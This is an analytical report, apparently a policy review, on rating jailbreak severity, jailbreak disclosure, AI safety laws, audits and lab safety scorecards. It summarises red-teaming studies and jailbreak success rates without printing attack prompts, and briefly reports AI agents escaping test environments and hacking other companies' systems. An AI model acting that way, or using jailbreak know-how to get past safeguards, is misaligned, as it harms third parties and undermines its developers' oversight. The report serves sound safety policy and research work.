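Gray Swan's contest total counts every jailbreak equally. This can mislead, because one jailbreak may give an attacker facts from a school textbook while another gives expert help with a weapon. A model with fifty trivial jailbreaks would look far worse than a model with one serious jailbreak, though it would be much safer to release. The total also rises as more people search for jailbreaks and submit more near-copies.

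Scale AI advises testers to score the user's request separately from the model's response, because an alarming request may get a vague answer and an innocent-sounding one may get working attack code. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, compared with under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two. Those percentages show how often each model fails, but testers need the two separate scores to learn how serious the failures are.

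### The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale

The Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for rating individual jailbreaks in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades how much capability an attacker gains, how wide the jailbreak's scope is and how easy it is to deploy. The scale follows the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. CVSS combines several ratings, such as how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do, into a score from 0 to 10, so that teams can fix the worst flaws first.

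0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, already had a CVSS-like score for jailbreaks before the Forum's proposal. It uses the score to sort the hundreds of submissions it receives each month.

Anthropic published a more detailed draft in July 2026, for cybersecurity only, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes, and the first three closely resemble the Forum's criteria:

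- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It gets the top score, 4, if the model's answers match the work of experts or greatly speed it up, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
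- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The levels have the same names as those in CVSS (none, low, medium, high and critical), and Anthropic intends each one to be several times more serious than the one below. On such a scale, adding scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. Unlike multiplying by zero, though, adding a score of 0 doesn't make the total zero, so the draft needs a special rule for jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing new. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

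#### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to do expert-level security work. The technique works on several types of task, but only someone skilled with language models can use it. The researcher took months to find it and has told only the developer. Later, someone posts it online. Eventually, other widely available models can do the same work without a jailbreak.

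| | When found | After the leak | Once other models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | Middling | Middling | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full marks | Not scored |
| Effect on the level | Provisional level from the sum | Higher sum, so the level may rise | CJS-0 |

A jailbreak's rating can change over time even if the model's behavior doesn't, because the rating also depends on circumstances outside the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that caused a worldwide scramble in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. CVSS base scores, by contrast, are meant to stay fixed, and Log4Shell's is still 10 out of 10. Because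 a jailbreak rating can change, it needs a date, and someone has to review it.

### What the ratings leave to judgement

Capability gain is the most important axis and probably the hardest to score. Scorers must know what attackers can already do with other models and tools, which changes every few months. They must also judge whether an answer would help an expert or only a novice. If the model produces many answers and only some work, the score should be lower, because the attacker needs the expertise to tell which ones work.

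Discoverability depends on facts that perhaps nobody has. A developer can know that one researcher has kept a jailbreak secret, but not whether a criminal has found it independently. A discoverability score of 0 could therefore make the jailbreak look less urgent than it is.

Adding up scores on the axes can also underrate a jailbreak that is narrow but very dangerous. To address this, Anthropic lets assessors raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the model reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is available soon. In biology, one complete answer could matter more than a hundred answers to other questions, so a scale for biological weapons should probably give breadth less weight.

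Unlike the Forum's criteria and Anthropic's axes, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explicitly rates jailbreaks higher when they affect more companies, on the reasoning that a tactic that breaks ten models is far more dangerous than one that breaks a single model. That seems right, since attackers could still use the tactic on other companies' products after one company fixed its own.

The Forum also depends on companies whose models the scale would rate. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to Congress in June as an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These firms benefit if a jailbreak that makes the news gets a low rating. But they also know the most about their own safeguards, and a scale that always favoured them would not help them persuade a government. The bigger problem is that outsiders rarely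 get the details of a dangerous jailbreak, so they would have to take the developer's rating on trust, whereas anyone with the details of a software flaw can calculate its CVSS score.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government cut off access to the model. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, also attribute the access cutoff to a jailbreak, which they call "alleged" and "narrow", and elsewhere say that Fable 5's cyber capabilities reportedly prompted the suspension. The two explanations are compatible because a jailbreak matters more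 when the model is more capable.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) confirms that the model was back by early July. According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported jailbreak. That figure covers only this one technique. Fable 5's filters also have a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block harmless security work more often.

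This case shows why a severity scale would be useful. If other available models could already do what the jailbreak unlocked, its capability gain was zero and suspending the model achieved little. But if the jailbreak let users find flaws that no other model could find, it might have justified drastic action even if it was narrow. Public accounts do not establish which was true. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued about severity in the same terms, although officials would still have had to decide what level justifies a suspension.

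Anthropic released its draft scale when the model returned. Anthropic wants developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks "in consistent terms". That is a sensible aim, but the company also had a recent reason to want a scale that rates some jailbreaks as minor. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats the draft as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion the software security field reached years ago.

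### How outside researchers report a jailbreak

A developer can fix a jailbreak only after learning of it, and its own testers will miss some. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Both have experience reporting such findings. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments.

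Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both use bug bounties, for which a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's express consent, so a researcher may have to stay silent long after a jailbreak has been fixed.

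Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 quite differently. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure after the suspension, not from the severity of the risk. That is plausible, since biological weapons are no less dangerous than cyberattacks. But cybersecurity has a long tradition of publishing flaws so that defenders can fix them, and publishing a way to get weapons advice helps defenders much less.

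Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Pressing the button brings no acknowledgement, and neither option has a place to describe how a jailbreak works. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

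Researchers may also violate developers' usage policies just by testing a model for harmful answers. Many companies offer "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who look for security flaws in good faith, but a company that excludes jailbreaks from its security programme may not extend that promise to researchers who look for them.

If a developer acknowledges a jailbreak report and someone later uses the jailbreak to cause harm, victims could cite the report as evidence of negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this legal risk may explain some of the companies' silence. They show that AI companies care about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it.

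#### Jailbreaks that affect several companies

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on models from three companies has no single place to report it. A non-disclosure agreement with one company may prevent the researcher from warning the other two, because the bounty terms do not clearly allow this.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example. An outside researcher still has to get one member to take the report seriously and pass it on. SpaceXAI is not a member, so a jailbreak that also works on Grok could stay unfixed there.

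### Proposed reforms and objections

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful answers and full prompts, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow them to warn governments and other affected companies;
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals;
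- accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm, instead of running contests that last a month or two;
- regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes with other developers, and disclose how much they use the Forum's channel.

They want an independent clearinghouse to be set up later. It would collect reports, grade them on one scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would get a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would pay researchers from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how quickly its developer fixed them. Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has helped companies coordinate fixes for software flaws since 1988.

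Google objects that problems like jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 supports the view that fixes can be quick, at least for one jailbreak. Even if a fix took a year, Google would be better off knowing about the problem from the start.

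A harder objection is that a general description published after OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed their products might still help someone attack models that nobody fixes, such as open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Keeping the full prompts secret reduces this risk, but a skilled reader may be able to work them out from the description.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public criteria to be detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, but in biology, a precise list of what makes an answer dangerous could help an attacker. Developers could publish a summary and show the detailed version only to vetted experts.

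A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. If developers funded it, it would depend on them financially, as the Forum does, unless governments contributed or the developers had no say over its budget.

These problems matter more for how to build a clearinghouse than for whether to build one, because the present system has dangers too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some people who find jailbreaks already post them on X instead of signing away the right to discuss them. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

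In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Outsiders can use it to report a jailbreak that affects several companies, but it still depends on those companies choosing to respond.

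## What laws, official accords and auditors require

California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. New York will require the same from January 2027 and Illinois from 2028. The European Union has a code of practice that describes what a framework should contain. None of these rules sets a minimum level of jailbreak resistance, and a developer can ignore an outsider's report of a jailbreak.

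| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same revenue threshold | Same revenue threshold |
| In force | Regulator can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 for new models, and from 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
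| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
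| Required level of jailbreak resistance | None | None | None | None |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that decline must still obey the Act. The chapter also says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

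A signatory's framework must contain:

- measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the company's model has not reached;
- the protections each tier calls for, and the criteria by which the company decides that a risk is acceptable;
- an estimate of when the company will have a model that reaches a higher tier;
- the points during development at which the company will run quick extra tests;
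- who is responsible for managing the risks, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed;
- how the company will update the framework.

The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

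A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Unlike the voluntary pledges that several developers have weakened, this rule makes no exception for companies whose competitors are careless. But each company writes its own acceptance criteria, so it could try to include such an exception in them.

Companies must also send the AI Office a report on each new model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safeguards and their limitations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let officials see what a test was like instead of relying on the company's summary. The public gets only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

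The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A developer whose model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, would have five days to report it after learning of its model's involvement.

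### Three American state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called the law a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have largely copied it.

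SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and put it into practice. The framework must explain:

- how the company sets capability thresholds and tests models against them;
- how it applies protections and decides whether they are adequate before release or extensive internal use;
- how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the protections;
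- how it secures unreleased model weights;
- how it responds to incidents, and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework;
- how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including models that evade its oversight.

With each new model, the company must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

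The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York's law could still become stronger than California's. The Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and could use it to specify how detailed a framework must be.

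Illinois kept the audit requirement, and from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also adds stronger whistleblower channels and bars Illinois towns and cities from making their own AI rules.

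### What the rules demand of safeguards

The European code comes closest to setting a standard for jailbreak resistance. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or retraining the model. Developers must take their release strategy into account, so a developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on filters that users can leave out.

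The code does not define "sufficiently", but it says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. A regulator could cite such results to argue that Grok's safeguards fell short of what other companies had already achieved. Nobody has yet tested that argument, and SpaceXAI could reply that the code allows different measures for different risks.

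SB 53 requires a company to describe how it applies protections and how it has outsiders assess them. It does not set a standard for how well the protections must work, and the New York and Illinois laws follow the same model. Lawmakers had some reason to avoid a number. OpenAI's reply to GAO's covert test showed that a legal limit of 1% would mean little without a definition of what to count. A law could instead name an official body to define the test and update it as attacks change.

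### When a company breaks its own framework

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow the framework it has published. This makes the framework legally binding, but it also makes precise commitments riskier for the developer than vague ones.

Suppose one company promises to keep the jailbreak success rate below 1% on a named test, another promises "appropriate safeguards", and researchers then find a rate of 5% for both. The first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty. The second can say it considered its safeguards appropriate, although its model is just as easy to jailbreak. A company that followed SaferAI's advice would therefore do better in SaferAI's ranking but take on more legal risk.

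A company can also rewrite a promise before breaking it. Under SB 53, the company must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it, but does not need approval. Another option is to keep its legal commitments in one document and its more ambitious ones in another. Anthropic, for instance, has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy, and a breach of the policy would probably be harder to punish under SB 53.

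The Illinois audits don't remove this weakness, because the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards, and a company could comply fully with a poor framework.

A developer with a vague framework can still violate SB 53 by omitting a required topic from it or by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. European officials have more room to act, since they can ask whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

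The American penalties are also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while a fine of 3% would be $600 million. A large developer may worry more about the embarrassment of an official finding, or its use as evidence in a lawsuit, than about the fine.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules began to apply, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

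By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The investigations could depend on whether the AI Act covers such tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to the tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Under the voluntary code, which helps companies comply with the Act, providers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. That supports the Commission's case, but the code can't extend the Act's scope.

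California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Such an allegation concerns what a careful developer would have done, so a vague framework would be less help as a defence. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until 2027 at the earliest.

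### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments over new rules. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

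Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
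- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety.

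The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

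These deadlines are for setting up the checks. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies may also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, so the auditors could spend their first weeks without settled criteria, though involving them early could help if they get a say in the standards. Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and the December commitments do not include publishing the results.

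The accord goes further than Illinois's requirements in one respect, because auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, not just whether the company followed its own procedures. But the accord has no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a good auditor's findings.

### What an audit would check

An "audit" can range from a few weeks of testing to years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

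| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with its filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
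| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, decision records, safety documents and staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring; collusion |
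| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible at the time. The researchers think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

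An audit must reach at least AAL-2 to show whether a company follows its framework. At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's account of what its staff do, so they could confirm that a company has a rule about stopping a release but not whether anyone obeyed it. At AAL-2, they could repeat some of the company's tests, read the decision records and interview the people involved. In Illinois, an audit at that level could cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation, so the fine alone gives companies little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

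The auditors would look at the whole company, because a model that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. A public chatbot might have excellent filters while staff use a more capable version without them. The company might also relax a filter the week after the audit, or protect the chatbot well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine governance and computing hardware as well as models, and to state the conditions under which their findings stop being valid.

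#### Access

At AAL-1, red-teamers can test the model with and without its filters, which helps show how much each layer contributes. At AAL-2, they can remove and examine all the protections and check that the model they test is the one customers use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against it, as financial auditors do.

Signatories of the European code must already give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. Many people who look for jailbreaks lack this kind of safe harbour.

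#### Pay

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be lenient to win the next contract, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. This arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries, and the White House accord includes it too. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

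The industry's small size makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, an audit firm's independence may be considered under threat if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If a firm audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and had no other work, each would provide about 17%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with clients outside frontier AI.

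Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could do this work, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they stand to benefit from demand for it. The paper's proposals on pay and share ownership would also restrict such organisations.

#### Freedom to publish

Under the proposal, the company's board and top executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary of what the auditors examined, at which level, and what they concluded. The company could write the summary if the auditors confirmed it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to leave out.

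The European code gives outside evaluators more control over publication than OpenAI has given its testers, who have needed its approval to publish before a release. Under the code, a company may delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. A company could invoke this exception whenever a jailbreak report contained enough detail for readers to repeat the attack.

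#### Audits so far

Brundage and colleagues count some recent assessments as early examples of AAL-1. METR's 2026 review of four developers' internal models went further in some ways, but it examined only the risk from the companies' own AI agents, not whether each company followed its whole framework. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found no independent review of any company's own safety tests.

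Researchers have also tried technology that lets auditors test a model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in one trial, which used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

The companies that signed the accord now need auditors at the same time, and few people have the necessary skills. Many of the people with those skills own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that former employees could work as specialists on part of an audit while someone without a financial stake leads it and signs the findings.

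## Where the assessments agree and why they conflict

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last among the five developers that appear on three scorecards. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the text of the companies' safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute graded promises, practice and outcomes together. For AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman scored seven companies on the actions he considers most important for averting an AI catastrophe. FAR.AI then tested models from four of the five companies for universal jailbreaks, and its results are consistent with that ranking.

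Each result applies to a particular date and to a particular framework or model:

| Developer | SaferAI: framework score (version) | AI Lab Watch: practice, 13 July 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall score, evidence to 3 June 2026 (model benchmarked) | FAR.AI: universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks, June and July 2026 (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (May 2025) | 27% | 2.66 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0 (Claude Fable 5) |
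| OpenAI | 33% (April 2025) | 17% | 2.28 (GPT-5.5) | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (2025 update) | 21% | 2.01 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 18 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | 21% (2025) | 5% | 1.32 (Muse Spark) | Not tested |
| xAI | 16% (August 2025) | 3% | 0.65 (Grok 4.3) | 63 (Grok 4.5) |
| Microsoft | 18% (2025) | 3% | Not graded | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 1% | 0.47 (V4 Pro) | Not tested |

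A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. For the five companies on all three scorecards, the correlation is 0.9 between the institute's ranking and each of the other two, and 0.7 between SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's. A random ordering of five companies would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time.

The scorecards agree much less about how good the companies are. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on whether their public behaviour matched eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but SaferAI gave it 33% and Stein-Perlman gave it 17%. OpenAI can keep most of its White House commitments while doing little of what Stein-Perlman thinks it should do.

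### Google DeepMind and Meta

SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch scored it sixteen points below. SaferAI gave credit for what Meta's framework promised. AI Lab Watch looked for what companies had done, and gave Meta 1% for risk assessment and Google DeepMind 29%. About 85% of Meta's small total at AI Lab Watch came from its support for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind above Meta in all six domains, including safety frameworks, though they read newer versions of the frameworks than SaferAI did.

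The research category also accounts for most of Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI on AI Lab Watch. Without that category, and with the other weights scaled up, the lead would shrink from almost four points to about one. Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgement calls and endorses his words more than his numbers. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, someone who helped design the site defended the numbers as a way to organise the material and guide readers to the interesting parts.

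Google DeepMind's strong research record did not make Gemini hard to jailbreak. AI Lab Watch's scores for misuse prevention did not predict jailbreak resistance either. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 4% and OpenAI 5%, yet a year later FAR.AI could break only Gemini. OpenAI may have improved more than Google DeepMind during that year. Timm and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

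### Do better frameworks lead to stronger safeguards?

FAR.AI's results for the four companies it tested match the order of SaferAI's scores. The two companies with the highest framework scores had the models that FAR.AI could not break, and Google DeepMind did better than xAI on both measures. But if frameworks were unrelated to safeguards, the results for four companies would still match this way by chance one time in twelve.

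A shared cause could also explain both results, since a company with more money, more safety staff or more concern about misuse might write a better framework and build better filters. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

Anthropic's history is better evidence than the ranking that a written framework can lead to a working safeguard. When Anthropic first applied its framework's ASL-3 protections, in May 2025, it deployed its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4. The framework plausibly led to the classifiers, although Anthropic might have built them anyway.

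Jailbreak resistance also varies within a company. Google DeepMind and xAI each have one framework, but FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for their current models in other domains and none in biology. The overall quality of a framework can't explain this difference. The choice of which risks to cover might, since voluntary commitments have concentrated on biology, but biology is also easier to protect without blocking paying customers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test many companies' safeguards before and after they revised their frameworks.

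### Why the jailbreak results differ

UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, and GAO obtained attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Timm and colleagues nevertheless found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are compatible because the testers were trying to do different things:

| | UK AISI | GAO | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Specialists | Investigators posing as novices | Software, plus one expert who chose attacks in advance |
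| Could adapt to the model's answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject | Biological misuse, in its best-known comparison | Explosives; physical attack on the electrical grid | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; explosives; cyber |
| Success | One attack that works across a range of requests | One feasible plan | One attack that works on 75% of the requests in a domain |
| Models | Systems from 2024 and 2025, in the same comparison | Those available in spring 2026 | Flagship models of June and July 2026 |
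| Effort | 10 minutes to more than 7 hours | Under 12 hours | 1,500 prepared attacks on each model |

Adaptive attacks probably account for most of the difference between UK AISI's and FAR.AI's results. Timm and colleagues left out these attacks, including the automated technique that UK AISI introduced in February 2026.

UK AISI can also get far more access than an ordinary customer. CyberScoop reports that when the institute tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. UK AISI's results are therefore closer to a worst case, while FAR.AI's show what someone could do with a large collection of known tricks.

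GAO's investigators needed far fewer harmful answers from a model than FAR.AI did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every attack gets a harmful answer to a random 5% of requests. No attack would come near FAR.AI's 75% threshold, so FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreaks. But an investigator with a single goal who tried 50 attacks would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

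The choice of subject matters less than it first appears, because FAR.AI's explosives requests cover building devices and planning attacks, which overlaps with GAO's bomb scenario. None of FAR.AI's domains covers a physical attack on the grid, but GAO assigned the platforms at random, so there was a five in six chance that ChatGPT, Claude or both got the bomb scenario.

Newer models are probably not the main explanation either. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, after GAO's tests, but FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

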